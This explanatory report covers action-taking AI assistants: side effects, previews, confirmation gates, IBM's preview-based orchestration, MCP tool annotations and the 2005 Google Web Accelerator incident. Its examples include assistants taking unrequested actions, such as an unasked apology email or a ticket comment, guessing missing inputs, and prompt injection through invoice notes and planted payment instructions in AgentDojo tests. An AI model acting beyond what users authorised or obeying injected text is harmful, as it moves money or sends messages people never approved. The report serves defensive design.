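# Previewing an AI assistant's actions before they run, and separating skills that change things from skills that only read

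## What an action-taking assistant does and what counts as a side effect

An action-taking assistant is a conversational AI system that can call software to change things, as well as answer questions. Companies connect such assistants to systems they already run, like accounting packages, mailboxes and customer databases, so that an employee can write "approve Dana's travel request" instead of finding the form and filling it in. The assistant combines a language model, which is a program that generates text, with ordinary software that holds the passwords and makes the calls. Its mistakes can result in a payment to the wrong company or an email that a customer has already read, rather than just a wrong sentence from a chatbot that only answers questions. To reduce that risk, developers separate the functions that change things from the functions that only read, and have the software show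 or simulate an action before it runs.

Each of those functions is a skill, which in this report means a callable piece of code with a name, some inputs and a result. The usual terms in developers' guides are "tool" and "function". In some products, "skill" also means a folder of written instructions that a model reads.

An invented company rents out warehouse space. One of its tenants, Hartwell Supplies, also sells it packaging, so the accounts staff think of Hartwell as a supplier. In March Hartwell paid two rent invoices twice, one for $1,840 and one for $620, so the company now owes it $2,460. A clerk writes to the finance assistant: "refund the duplicate payments to Hartwell Supplies". The assistant has four skills.

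| Skill | Inputs | What comes back | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search invoices | Customer, dates, payment status | Matching invoices and payments | Nothing that matters to anyone |
| Check a credit score | Company name or registration number | A score | Possibly a mark on that company's credit file |
| Issue a refund | Account, amount, invoice number | A payment reference | Less money in the bank |
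| Email the supplier | Recipient, subject, text | Notice that the message went out | A message in someone else's inbox |

### From a sentence to a payment

The application sends the model the clerk's sentence together with a list of skills. Each entry in the list has a name, a plain description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the skill takes. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, gives issuing refunds for a lost order as one example of what a skill might do.

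The model then generates either text for the user or a structured request, which consists of the name of a skill and a value for each input. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." For the Hartwell refund, the first request would be something like "search invoices, customer Hartwell Supplies, status paid". Nothing happens in the accounting system until the company's own code reads the request and calls the system. The code then adds the answer to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

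On the next pass the model has the list of payments, so it can generate a refund request with an account, an amount and an invoice number. The code calls the bank, the bank returns a payment reference, and the model generates a request for the other refund. The loop ends when the model's output contains only text, such as "I have refunded both payments." Because that sentence is generated like any other text, a clerk who wants to know whether Hartwell has its money would check the payment reference.

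Previews and approvals both depend on the gap between the model's request and the call to the bank. During that gap, the refund is only a few lines of text and no money has moved, so whoever runs the code can inspect the request, simulate it, hold it or discard it. This is possible only when the company's own software runs the skill. Anthropic's servers run a few skills, such as web search, and have usually finished by the time the response reaches the application, so the company's code can't intervene.

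Many assistants reach their skills through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for finding and calling outside tools. The loop is the same but has one more party. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification distinguishes a client, the software on the assistant's side, from a server, which offers the skills. The client fetches the server's list of skills, receives the model's selection, sends the call and returns the result to the model, so the model does not contact the server directly. Larger assistants may also have an orchestrator, which decides which agent or skill handles a request. An agent here is a bundle of skills for one kind of task.

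### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is a change that a skill leaves behind outside the conversation, such as a sent email, a moved payment or a used-up quota. Unlike a side effect in medicine, it can be the intended result. When a clerk asks the assistant to issue a refund, the refund is a side effect of the refund skill, even though it is the reason for calling the skill.

A read-only skill returns information and should change nothing that matters to anyone. Searching invoices is a clear example. A side-effecting skill changes records, money, messages, permissions or anything else outside the conversation, as the refund and the email both do. *A Conversational Digital Assistant for Intelligent Process Automation* (Rizk, Isahagian and colleagues, 2020), which describes an IBM design for this type of assistant, makes the same distinction and calls side-effecting skills "world-changing".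 It classes sending email as world-changing, but not reading it. The credit check is a hard case because the paper classes it as world-changing too, although the person who runs it only wants a number.

The words "that matters to anyone" are needed because almost all software changes something when it runs. An invoice search may add a line to an access log, and nobody would want a warning about that. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark that counts the changes an assistant makes without the user's authority, makes a similar exemption. It does not count marking an email as read if the assistant also replies to or forwards that email.

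A small technical change can also matter a great deal. Sending an email only adds one message to a mailbox, but Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, class it with deletions and payments as a change that nobody can take back, because the recipients have read it. They classify changes by consequence rather than mechanism, which also seems the right way to read the definition of a side effect.

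### Four ways the refund can go wrong

A model can select the wrong skill. If the clerk wants to refund Hartwell and the model selects the email skill, it may tell Hartwell that its money is on the way when no refund exists. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) uses the term "functional confusion" for choosing wrongly between similar skills, such as selecting a text-message skill when the user wanted an email. A model can also generate the name of a skill that doesn't exist. That is usually less serious, because the software finds nothing to run and returns an error, while a real skill runs even if it's the wrong one.

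The model can select the right skill but give it the wrong inputs. The company has another tenant, Hartwell Medical Supplies, and the model fills in that tenant's account when it selects the refund skill. The software can check that the amount is a number and that the account exists, and both checks pass, but neither shows which Hartwell the clerk meant.

The clerk's sentence also omits the dates, invoice numbers and account. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of work on how such systems fail, describes how models tend to fill in a missing input with a plausible value when they should ask the user. Developers can make this mistake less likely by following OpenAI's advice not to make the model fill in anything the application already knows. If the clerk started from Hartwell's account page, for example, the code could supply the account so that the model would not have to guess it.

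An assistant can take the right action at the wrong time. Suppose Hartwell's second payment of $620 is still pending when the clerk asks for the refund. The assistant sends the correct amount to the correct company against the correct invoice. Two days later Hartwell's bank rejects the pending payment, so the clerk's company has refunded money it never received. A refund can also come too late, if a colleague already returned the $1,840 by hand that morning.

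*ToolCritic* (2025) describes a system for detecting errors of this kind in dialogue. It includes a category for premature calls and notes that one such call can lead to other errors. In the Hartwell case, if the model requests the refund before searching the invoices, it has no invoice number to put in the request, so the timing error also causes an input error.

**The model may take an action the user never wanted.** It refunds both payments correctly, then emails Hartwell to apologise for the company's billing error. The clerk didn't ask for an email, and the double payment was Hartwell's own mistake. In a similar case from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the assistant writes the reply but also comments on a linked internal ticket. Mistakes like this are easy to miss because the requested task gets done, so a clerk who checks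 only that the two refunds went out won't notice the email.

Whether an action is unwanted depends on the person, and another clerk might have wanted the email. An unwanted action can also start outside the conversation, through prompt injection, where the assistant mistakes text in material it reads, such as the notes field of an invoice, for an instruction.

### Preview, execution, confirmation and gate

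A preview is the software's description of what an action would do, produced without running the action. For the clerk's request, a good one might read: "Refund $1,840 and $620 to Hartwell Supplies, account ending 4471, for invoices 2041 and 2058. Second payment on invoice 2058 still pending." The clerk would have a fair chance of spotting the wrong Hartwell, and the last sentence shows that the refund is too early. Without that sentence, the preview would still be accurate, but the clerk would have no way to see the timing problem.

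Execution is the run, in which the code calls the bank and the money moves. Confirmation, or approval, is a person's decision to let one proposed action run. Here, the clerk's approval covers these two refunds, but not an email afterwards or a third refund next week.

A gate is software outside the model that stops an action until some condition holds. An instruction to the model such as "always ask before you pay anyone" often looks the same to the user, but it is not a gate, because nothing else stops the payment if the model fails to follow it. With a gate, the model can still generate the refund request, but, as OpenAI puts it in its guidance on approvals, "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building assistants, has sample code for a reimbursement skill in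 which a short function holds any amount above 1,000 until an answer arrives. A gate can also work without a person's approval. The company could have its gate refuse any refund to an account other than the one the original payment came from, which would stop the money going to Hartwell Medical without anyone having to notice the name.

Preview and confirmation are easy to confuse because they tend to appear on screen together. A post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) on the labels that servers attach to their tools gives the example of a user who wants to clear out old files. The assistant selects a delete skill, and a dialog lists the files before any are deleted. The list is the preview, and the user's click on "yes" is the confirmation.

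PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line language, has separate switches for previewing a command and confirming it. According to Microsoft's *Common Parameter Names*, `WhatIf` makes a command describe its effects without performing any action, while `Confirm` makes it prompt the user for confirmation. In *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, Marquette uses `WhatIf` with a command to delete everything in a folder. PowerShell prints a line for each of the three files it would have removed, but doesn't prompt him or delete anything. With `Confirm`, a delete command waits for his answer and deletes the file if he answers yes.

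Software can use a preview with no person involved. In the design by Rizk and colleagues, the orchestrator collects a preview response from every agent, scores the responses and chooses which agent should act. On a smaller scale, the finance assistant's code could simulate the two refunds, compare their total with what Hartwell overpaid, and drop the request if the figures differ, all before the clerk sees anything.

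The reverse fault is probably more common. The software asks for confirmation but gives the person very little to judge by. One of the Agent Development Kit samples pauses for confirmation with a prompt that shows only the reimbursement amount. If the finance assistant did the same, the clerk might recognise the $1,840 figure and approve the payment without seeing that it would go to Hartwell Medical.

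Showing the call's inputs helps only partly. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, actions that write data need confirmation by default, and the user can open and review the call's full inputs first. For a refund, those inputs might be an amount, an invoice number and "account 7731", and the clerk would still have to know which Hartwell has that account.

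## Why assistants were given a preview mode: comparing options without acting on them

In the refund example, a clerk reads the preview and decides. In early research on assistants that act through other software, the preview usually went to another program. That program compared several possible actions, and the preview gave it an estimate of each without running the ones it would reject.

### Planning a trip without buying the tickets

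In the early 2000s, researchers were working on software that would run errands by calling web services, which are programs that other programs can use over the internet. McIlraith and Son (2002), in *Adapting Golog for Composition of Semantic Web Services*, wanted to turn a request such as "Make the travel arrangements for my KR2002 conference trip" into a series of these calls. They separated information-gathering services, such as a map service that returns a driving time, from world-altering services, such as one that sells airline tickets. This is almost the same as separating skills that only read from skills that change things.

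Their planner starts from a general procedure for arranging travel, written in the logic programming language Golog, and adapts it to one traveller. In their example, Marielle will fly only if the drive would take more than three hours, and she must be home on certain dates. The procedure leaves some choices open, such as whether to fly and rent a car on arrival or drive a rental car the whole way. If a choice breaks one of her rules, the planner backtracks, returning to that choice and trying the other option.

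Backtracking doesn't help much once the planner has spent Marielle's money. If it buys the flight and then finds no rental car at the other end, it can go back to the earlier choice, but she still has the ticket. The planner could avoid this by calling no services until the plan was complete. But without driving times or fares, it would need a separate branch for every answer a service might give, which would make the search much larger.

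McIlraith and Son's solution was to run the information-gathering services for real and only simulate the world-altering ones. The rule for driving times calls Yahoo's map service during planning, so the planner works with one actual driving time. To simulate a purchase, the planner changes its own description of the world. One rule in the code states that a traveller owns a ticket after buying one that was available, so the planner records that Marielle owns the ticket and continues. If the plan fails later, it drops that record, and no money has been spent. The planner cannot buy a ticket while planning because the rule for buying one makes no outside call.

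The result is a list of world-altering calls to run afterwards. McIlraith and Son mention only in a footnote that the software could show the list to a person for approval before running it.

The method works only if the facts the planner gathers stay true until it acts on them. McIlraith and Son call this "reasonable persistence". They expect it to hold for flight schedules and shop merchandise but not for stock prices, and they suggest repeating the queries during execution when it is in doubt. The plan's own steps must not change those facts either. They argue that under these conditions the finished plan does as well as a program that acts immediately and happens to make the right choice every time.

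The queries also have to be harmless, since the planner runs them for options it may never use. In *Information Gathering During Planning for Web Service Composition*, Kuter, Sirin and colleagues (2005) built a later planner that explores other options while it waits for slow services. They warn that if an information service changes the world, the change may invalidate steps already in the plan. They would allow a service that charges a small fee if the plan doesn't involve money, an exception that would be of little use to a finance assistant.

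McIlraith and Son let their planner query live services but never ran the world-altering services, "for obvious practical (and financial!) reasons". Their tests therefore don't show how often a finished plan would have failed at the ticket purchase.

### Skills and agents in the IBM design

IBM researchers met a similar problem in office assistants. *A Unified Conversational Assistant Framework for Business Process Automation* (Rizk, Bhandwalder and colleagues, January 2020) describes their design. The July paper by Rizk and colleagues, cited in the previous section for the term "world-changing", gives the selection procedure as an algorithm.

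The design has three kinds of skill. An understand skill works out what the user wants and picks out details such as names and dates. It can be a trained language classifier or a search for a key phrase. An act skill does the work, such as querying a database or submitting an application, and a respond skill turns the result into a sentence or a chart. The design divides act skills into world-changing and non-world-changing ones.

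An agent joins these skills into a sequence. In Travelbot, IBM's test assistant for travel requests, the agent that approves and rejects requests has four act skills. Three look up employees, papers and travel prices, and the fourth moves the request forward. A single world-changing skill like this makes the whole agent unsafe to run as an experiment.

Developers who add an agent have to follow a contract, which is a fixed agreement about what goes in and what comes out. The agent receives the user's message and the current context, meaning the shared information about the conversation so far. It can return four things:

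| Part of the contract | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Preview response | A response produced without running any world-changing skill |
| Execute response | The response after a full run, which may change the world |
| Updated context | The shared information as it stands after the run |
| Confidence | In the July version, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the agent understood the message and how relevant its response is |

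A small-talk agent changes nothing, so its preview and its full run are the same. An agent that only queries a database may still have a separate preview, because a full query can be slow. IBM counts a credit check as world-changing, so an agent can't run one during a preview.

### Choosing before or after the agents respond

An a priori orchestrator chooses an agent based on the message and information about the agents, then runs only that agent. It doesn't need previews because the other agents never run, but everything depends on that first choice. *Project CLAI* (2020), which describes a command-line assistant, calls the accuracy of this step a "single bottleneck".

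A posterior orchestrator, like the one in IBM's design, chooses after every agent has responded to the message. *A Bandit Approach to Posterior Dialog Orchestration Under a Budget* (Upadhyay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) explains that this should work at least as well as a priori orchestration, because the posterior orchestrator has the same information plus the responses.

In Upadhyay and colleagues' version, though, the orchestrator gets those responses by executing the skills. That is acceptable for skills that answer questions. Running them takes time and some charge for each call, so the paper is about which skills to run on a limited budget. But if a skill approves travel requests, running it to get a response would approve the request before the orchestrator had decided whether it should be approved.

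A preview mode lets an assistant compare options without acting on them. In the January paper, Rizk and colleagues require separate preview and execute modes for agents that perform world-changing actions under a posterior orchestrator. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explainable Composition of Aggregated Assistants* that a preview must have no side effects "in case the agent is not selected". Their preview returns only the probability that the agent can do something useful with the message. A program can compare a score of 0.8 with one of 0.6, but a manager could hardly use the score alone to decide whether to approve a trip.

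Requesting a preview from every agent for every message makes the assistant slower as more agents are added. In the July paper, Rizk and colleagues suggest choosing a shortlist of agents first and running previews only for those. Older programs are harder to include because many have no preview mode. The algorithm in Sreedharan and colleagues' paper gives an agent without a preview a score of 0, so the orchestrator would never choose it if the threshold were above zero. Rizk and colleagues propose an orchestrator that tracks the conversation and uses that information in place of the missing preview.

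### Score, select and sequence

IBM's posterior orchestrator works in three steps. First it gives each agent a score:

s = max(c, κ)

Here c is the agent's confidence and κ is its "stickiness", which is 1 if the orchestrator selected the agent on the previous turn and the agent is waiting for the user's answer, and 0 otherwise. The score is the larger of c and κ.

The selector then chooses the agent with the highest score, if that score is above a threshold T. If no agent passes, the assistant treats the message as outside its scope. The selector can also choose several agents, which a sequencer then puts in order. In IBM's loan example, one agent extracts an applicant's details from a PDF and another applies the bank's rules to them, so the extraction has to come first.

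Suppose a manager asks Travelbot "How many travel requests does John Smith have?", a question from IBM's sample dialogues, and then "How many requests did I approve?" The confidences below are invented. The threshold is 0.5, and no agent is waiting for an answer, so each score equals the confidence.

| Agent | "How many travel requests does John Smith have?" | "How many requests did I approve?" |
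|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about requests | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Approves and rejects requests | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Looks up publications | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Makes small talk | 0.05 | 0.06 |

For the first question, only the query agent passes the threshold. The orchestrator runs it, and the manager learns that Smith has one request. The approving agent also received the message, and its preview might have been "Approve John Smith's request". The orchestrator discards that preview, and the request stays pending. If the orchestrator had run every agent to get its response, the approving agent would have approved Smith's trip on the manager's behalf.

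The orchestrator picks the wrong agent for the manager's second question. The approving agent's understand skill searches for the word "approve", finds it and returns 0.81, while the query agent returns 0.74. The orchestrator therefore runs the approving agent, which takes Smith's request from the context because the manager has just asked about it. The agent approves Smith's trip, although the manager only wanted a number.

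The approving agent's preview could have been accurate here, and the manager would have seen at once that "Approve John Smith's request" is the wrong response to a question that starts with "how many". But the scoring formula uses only the confidence and the stickiness, so the wording of the preview doesn't affect which agent wins. The preview mode stops the losing agents from changing anything, but it gives no protection when the wrong agent wins.

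A threshold of 0.85 would have prevented this approval. It would also have excluded the query agent, so the manager would have had to rephrase her question, but that is a much less serious failure. The first question, which scored 0.90, would still have worked.

Stickiness can cause the same mistake even when confidence is low. For example, the approving agent might ask which of two requests the manager means, and she might reply, "How many requests did I approve?" The agent's confidence might be only 0.10, but its stickiness is 1, so its score is 1 and no other agent can score higher. Rizk and colleagues recognise that users change the subject mid-conversation and that the assistant should handle this properly. With this formula, the approving agent itself has to detect that the message doesn't answer its question.

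The scores are also comparable only if the agents' confidences mean the same thing. Different developers build the agents, so a 0.81 from one may be a weaker sign than a 0.74 from another. Sreedharan and colleagues require calibrated confidences for the posterior approach. The scoring step should correct for these differences, which it can't do by just taking the larger number.

The IBM papers also suggest that the selector could learn from users' feedback. That seems reasonable for agents that answer questions, where a bad choice produces a useless answer. But if the selector wrongly chooses an agent that grants approvals, the feedback arrives after the approval has gone through.

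### What the IBM design leaves unprotected

In the published Travelbot dialogue, a manager types "Approve John Smith's request", and the assistant replies that the application "has been approved". It doesn't first show her which application it found or ask her to confirm. Her instruction was clear, so perhaps she wouldn't have wanted another question, but the assistant would also have skipped confirmation if the orchestrator had misread her. In IBM's example process, a director makes the final decision after the manager, so a mistaken approval would still reach a second person. That protection comes from the company's travel procedure, and a refund skill might not have a similar check.

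Access control depends on the individual agents. Employees shouldn't be able to approve travel requests, but the orchestrator sends their messages to the approving agent anyway and relies on that agent to decline. If the agent's developer leaves out the check, the orchestrator has no check of its own.

The preview mode depends on developers in the same way. The contract forbids world-changing actions during a preview, but the published algorithm doesn't check whether agents comply. Because the orchestrator requests a preview from every agent for every message, an agent with a faulty preview could change records when someone types "hello".

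The evidence for the design is thin. In the January paper, Rizk and colleagues built assistants for travel requests and loan applications in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from live systems. They discussed performance, coding overhead, scalability and agent overlap, and acknowledged that agents with overlapping functions may conflict, as they did in the invented example. The July paper reports that the assistant handled users' varied requests successfully. Neither paper reports how often the orchestrator chose the wrong agent or how many unwanted actions the preview mode prevented. The case for previews here rests on the design's logic, which is sound for the agents the orchestrator doesn't choose.

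### Rehearsing on invented data

A more recent system, an agent called Randori, uses simulation to debug a plan before it runs. Garby, Gordon and Sands wrote it in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for building assistants that they present in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026). Randori has a language model write a short program for the whole task, such as finding a bill and paying it. The first attempt often contains errors, so the model needs several tries.

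Retrying with real data causes two problems. First, a program that fails halfway may already have sent a payment, and the next attempt could send it again. Second, to defend against prompt injection, the Randori language labels outside material, such as the contents of a file, as untrusted, and the label spreads to everything that the material influences. If a failed attempt has read such a file, the next program carries the label too, and the payment skill may then not run.

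Randori therefore practises in a mock state, an artificial copy of the bank account and files. The skill that sends money accepts its usual inputs and returns the state unchanged. The skill that reads a file returns the same placeholder sentence for every file. Most other read-only skills work normally, but on the artificial data. Practice ends when a program runs without an error or no retries remain. The model then writes a final version for the real account.

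McIlraith and Son's planner, by contrast, used real flight schedules and simulated only the purchases. Randori simulates the reading as well, because text from outside can carry an attack. Because a practice run gathers no real facts, Randori doesn't need to assume that those facts will stay true, but the run can't show whether the program will find the right bill or pay the right person.

Practice differs from the real run in other ways. The final program is new text, and the instructions tell the model to remove any names or phrases it took from the mock data, so the program that runs may differ from the one that passed. The mock state also doesn't raise errors about untrusted data, so a program can pass in practice and then fail in the real run when a skill rejects a labelled input. Garby and colleagues list this among the things they would improve.

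Garby and colleagues tested Randori on the simulated bank in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants carry out tasks while some of the material they read contains planted instructions. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs correctly. Across three models, it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. This resistance probably comes mostly from the labels and from writing the program before any outside text comes in. The tests didn't include a version without the practice phase, so its contribution is unknown.

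In both successful attacks, the user had asked the assistant to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. During practice, that file contained only the placeholder sentence.

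## Sorting skills by what they change

IBM's preview mode relies on developers to mark each skill correctly with a single yes or no. That mark determines what a preview may run, but developers also have to decide what the code should do if the bank's reply never arrives, and which calls someone should review before they run.

### Four questions about each skill

A developer can sort most skills by asking whether the skill changes anything outside the conversation, whether the organisation can undo the change, whether repeating the call is harmless, and whether the call reaches outsiders. The answers determine which of these the software should do:

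- run the skill freely, whenever the model requests it
- run it speculatively, for an option that the software may then reject, as McIlraith and Son's planner did with driving times
- retry it automatically when a reply goes missing
- make the call wait until a person or another check lets it through

A skill that changes nothing can normally run freely, even before the assistant knows whether it needs the result, and the code can retry it as often as necessary. If the assistant searches Hartwell's invoices three times, it loses only a little time.

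A change that staff can reverse by themselves is less dangerous than one they can't. The accounts staff can mark an invoice as disputed and remove the mark a minute later. They can't reverse a refund by themselves, because Hartwell then has the money and has to agree to send it back. Even a reversible change may have to be reversed by a deadline. If the disputed mark stops an overnight payment run, removing it the next morning is too late.

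Repetition matters because networks lose replies. Suppose the code asks the bank to refund Hartwell $1,840 and the connection drops before the bank replies. The bank may already have paid, so if the code sends the request again, Hartwell could receive $3,680. Marking an invoice as disputed is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, so the code can retry it. An idempotent action can still do harm. Deleting a customer's folder is idempotent, but it destroys the customer's files.

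An action that reaches outsiders is hard to take back because someone else now has the money or has read the message. Skills that only read can reach outsiders too. A web search changes nothing, but it sends the search terms outside the company, and a search for "Hartwell Supplies late with rent" gives the search provider information about a tenant.

| Skill | Changes anything? | Can staff undo it? | Harmless to repeat? | Reaches outsiders? | Treatment |
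|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search invoices | No | Nothing to undo | Yes | No | Run freely or speculatively, and retry |
| Search the web | No | Nothing to undo | Yes | Yes, through the search terms | Run freely unless the terms are confidential |
| Mark an invoice as disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Run when the user asks, and retry |
| Add a note to an invoice | Yes | Yes | No, it adds a second note | No | Run when the user asks, but check before retrying |
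| Issue a refund | Yes | No | No | Yes | Wait |
| Email the supplier | Yes | No | No | Yes | Wait |

### Queries, commands and safe requests

The rule that a question shouldn't change anything is much older than AI assistants. *Command Query Separation* (Fowler, 2005) credits the term to Bertrand Meyer's book *Object-Oriented Software Construction*. Meyer divided a software component's functions into queries, which return a result without changing anything observable, and commands, which change something and return no result. One of his slides gives the rule as "Asking a question shouldn't change the answer". In his chapter *Designing Class Interfaces*, he concludes that a function that returns a result generally shouldn't also change something around it.

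Suppose an accounting program has a function that returns the next invoice number and also marks it as used. A programmer who calls it to show the number on screen creates a gap in the company's invoice numbers. If the program has one function for looking at the number and another for claiming it, anyone can look as often as they want without using it up.

Assistants follow Meyer's rule that queries must not change anything, but not his rule that commands must not return data. A refund skill, for example, is a command, but it also has to return a payment reference.

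HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request web pages, has a similar rule. Every request has a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting a form. The early version of the protocol reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods* already had a convention that GET requests should only retrieve things. The current standard, RFC 9110 (2022), calls a method "safe" if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that the sender neither asks for nor expects a change on the server.

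This definition covers only what the sender asks for, so a safe request can still have side effects. Most servers log every request, and RFC 9110 still counts the request as safe, even though the log could eventually fill the disk and crash the server. Clicking on an advertisement can also be a safe request, even though it may charge the advertiser. The sender didn't ask for these effects and so isn't accountable for them.

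That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility between strangers on the internet, but it is too lenient for a company's own assistant. The advertising charge, unlike a log line, matters to the advertiser. If an assistant clicked on fifty advertisements while comparing prices, its requests would be safe under HTTP, but the advertisers would be charged for the clicks.

### When a program clicked every link

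Google released a test version of a program called Web Accelerator on 4 May 2005. It made browsing seem faster by fetching linked pages before the user clicked on them. It did this by running GET requests speculatively, which is fine as long as they only read.

Two days later Jason Fried (2005) warned other developers about it in *Google Web Accelerator*. Fried was president of 37signals, a Chicago software company that had launched an organiser called Backpack that week. After a few customers reported that their Backpack pages were "disappearing", 37signals found that the accelerator was following every link on a page, including links that deleted things. Customers had installed the program on their own computers, so it also worked on pages behind their passwords.

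Some web applications showed a box asking "Are you sure you want to delete this?", but it gave no protection against the accelerator. The box was a script that ran in the browser when a person clicked the link, and the accelerator requested the link's address directly without running the script. An assistant has the same weakness if its confirmation exists only in the chat window and other software can call the skill without going through that window.

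Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that customers had also complained of deleted accounts, and that 37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause. One commenter on Fried's post said that the accelerator had deleted important sales leads from his company's database. Another couldn't use his webmail because the accelerator followed the sign-out link as soon as he signed in. A third had built a system that locked a record for everyone else when someone opened it for editing, so he expected prefetching to lock every record on the page.

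The evidence for how often this happened is patchy. Some commenters tested the accelerator on their own pages and found that it did not follow their delete links. Marissa Mayer of Google told Hicks that it skipped addresses with a question mark because Google assumed that links for actions such as deletion would usually contain one. She accepted that this assumption could be wrong.

Developers disagreed about who was at fault. Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals blamed Google in *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, and argued under Fried's post that developers had long treated password-protected pages as out of reach for automatic programs. Many who replied to him blamed the applications, because the HTTP standard of the time said GET requests "SHOULD NOT" take actions. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that in internet standards "SHOULD NOT" is a recommendation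 that allows exceptions. He later changed his mind, because a malicious web page could trigger the same links through a logged-in user's browser. Fried conceded to Hicks that a deletion should technically use a button, which can send a POST request.

RFC 9110 now has a firmer rule that if an address selects an action such as deletion, the site's owner must disable that action for safe requests. Both sides had a point in 2005, but customers still lost their pages. The accelerator assumed that GET requests would change nothing, and many developers had not built their sites that way. An orchestrator that runs every skill marked read-only takes the same risk, because its own developers' labels may be wrong.

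### The four labels in the Model Context Protocol

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can attach labels called tool annotations to each of its skills. There are four, apart from a display title. The MCP maintainers' post on annotations gives each one's default and an example of how the assistant's client software might use it.

| Label | Meaning if true | Value assumed if missing | Possible use |
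|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The skill doesn't modify its environment | False | If true, skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The skill may delete or overwrite, as well as add | True | If true, show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | If true, retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The skill deals with outside entities, such as websites | True | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

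By default, a client should assume that a skill without labels changes things, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outsiders. According to the maintainers, many servers have no labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

The labels match the four questions fairly well, except for the question about undoing. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for its C# toolkit, defines a skill as non-destructive if it makes "only additive updates", so sending an email isn't destructive. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* tells developers to set the destructive label to true if the outcome is irreversible or hard to reverse, which would include the email and the refund. A developer whose server has to work with both definitions should probably choose true when they conflict, since the worst result is an unnecessary warning.

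Definitions of "read-only" also vary. Under the C# documentation, a read-only skill can have no side effects except using computing resources, and it cannot create data "in any system". Taken literally, this would exclude any search that leaves a line in an access log, so HTTP's rule is more practical.

The maintainers reviewing the original proposal disagreed about whether the labels would be useful. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, thought the information would be valuable if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client could use a label "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even the title. They compromised by calling each label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

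The Model Context Protocol project released its current specification on 28 July 2026, and it keeps that compromise. Clients must treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol changelog (2026) lists no changes to the four labels. The maintainers write that, in practice, most clients treat a user's decision to install a server as enough reason to trust it.

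Hosmer's position seems right for labels that reduce caution. A client that skips confirmation because an unknown server labels a skill as read-only lets that server control whether the user is asked, which a malicious server could exploit. But a client loses little by showing a warning when an unknown server labels a skill as destructive, even if it doesn't trust the server.

OpenAI reviews the labels on apps that developers submit to ChatGPT. The submission guidelines in OpenAI's *Apps SDK* say that a read-only skill must have no side effects and be safe to retry. Anything that sends data outside the current boundary, such as posting a message or uploading a file, counts as a write, so that ChatGPT can ask for confirmation or run it in a preview mode. Developers have to justify each label, and OpenAI lists wrong or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. The review gives users more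 reason to trust these labels than unchecked ones from an unknown developer, but OpenAI still tells developers that labels don't replace authorisation, validation or confirmation on their own servers.

### Skills that are hard to sort

Rizk and colleagues class the credit check as world-changing, though it looks read-only, because a large number of checks counts against the loan applicant. The company can't undo a check by itself, and a retry after a lost reply may add another. If an orchestrator ran a real check for each of four competing agents, the applicant could end up with four checks for one loan. A developer can reduce the problem by offering one skill that reads the last stored score and another that orders a new check. Only the second skill then has to wait.

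Metered queries cost money or use up a limited number of calls. Rizk and colleagues suggest that developers can treat these as world-changing too, to keep the cost down. But asking for approval each time is excessive if a query costs two cents and the clerk has asked for the answer. It makes more sense to let the skill run without asking when the user needs it, up to a spending limit, but not speculatively, because fifty discarded previews would cost a dollar.

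The law in some fields requires an audit record for every query. ploeh blog's *Applications and their side effects* (2015) describes auditing as perhaps the most common situation in which programmers can't see how to follow Meyer's rule. If a nurse asks an assistant for a patient's file, the record is accurate and does no harm. But if the assistant also opens three other files speculatively, the audit trail shows the nurse looking at patients she never asked about, and she may have to explain why. An assistant can therefore run audited searches freely when the user asks for them, but it shouldn't run them speculatively.

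Reading an email may also send the sender a read receipt. A supplier in a payment dispute might take this to mean that the company has accepted the new terms, or at least has no excuse for not replying. The developer can usually avoid this by switching off receipts when the skill fetches messages. If the mail system doesn't allow that, the skill reaches people outside the company and shouldn't run on messages that nobody asked it to open.

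A browser skill can read a page with one call and place an order with the next. The developer could block every method except GET in that skill and put form submission in a separate skill that waits for approval. This doesn't catch every action, because some sites also take actions on GET requests, as the Web Accelerator case showed. It also blocks some harmless reading, because many sites use POST for complicated searches, and a program can't tell from the method alone whether a POST request is a search or a purchase. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), would give those searches their own method, explicitly safe and idempotent, so software could retry them automatically.

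A skill that calls other skills should have the most cautious label of any skill it can call. If "prepare month-end report" can email the result to a customer, it should be sorted as a skill that sends email, even if it usually sends nothing.

It is harder to tell whether a skill is safe to retry when it combines several steps. Suppose a skill reads a customer's credit balance of $100 and then sets it to $110 to add a $10 goodwill payment. Reading the balance twice is harmless, and so is setting it to $110 twice. But if the whole skill runs twice, the second run reads $110 and sets the balance to $120. The developer therefore has to check whether the whole sequence is idempotent, even if each step is.

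### Splitting a skill or sorting each call

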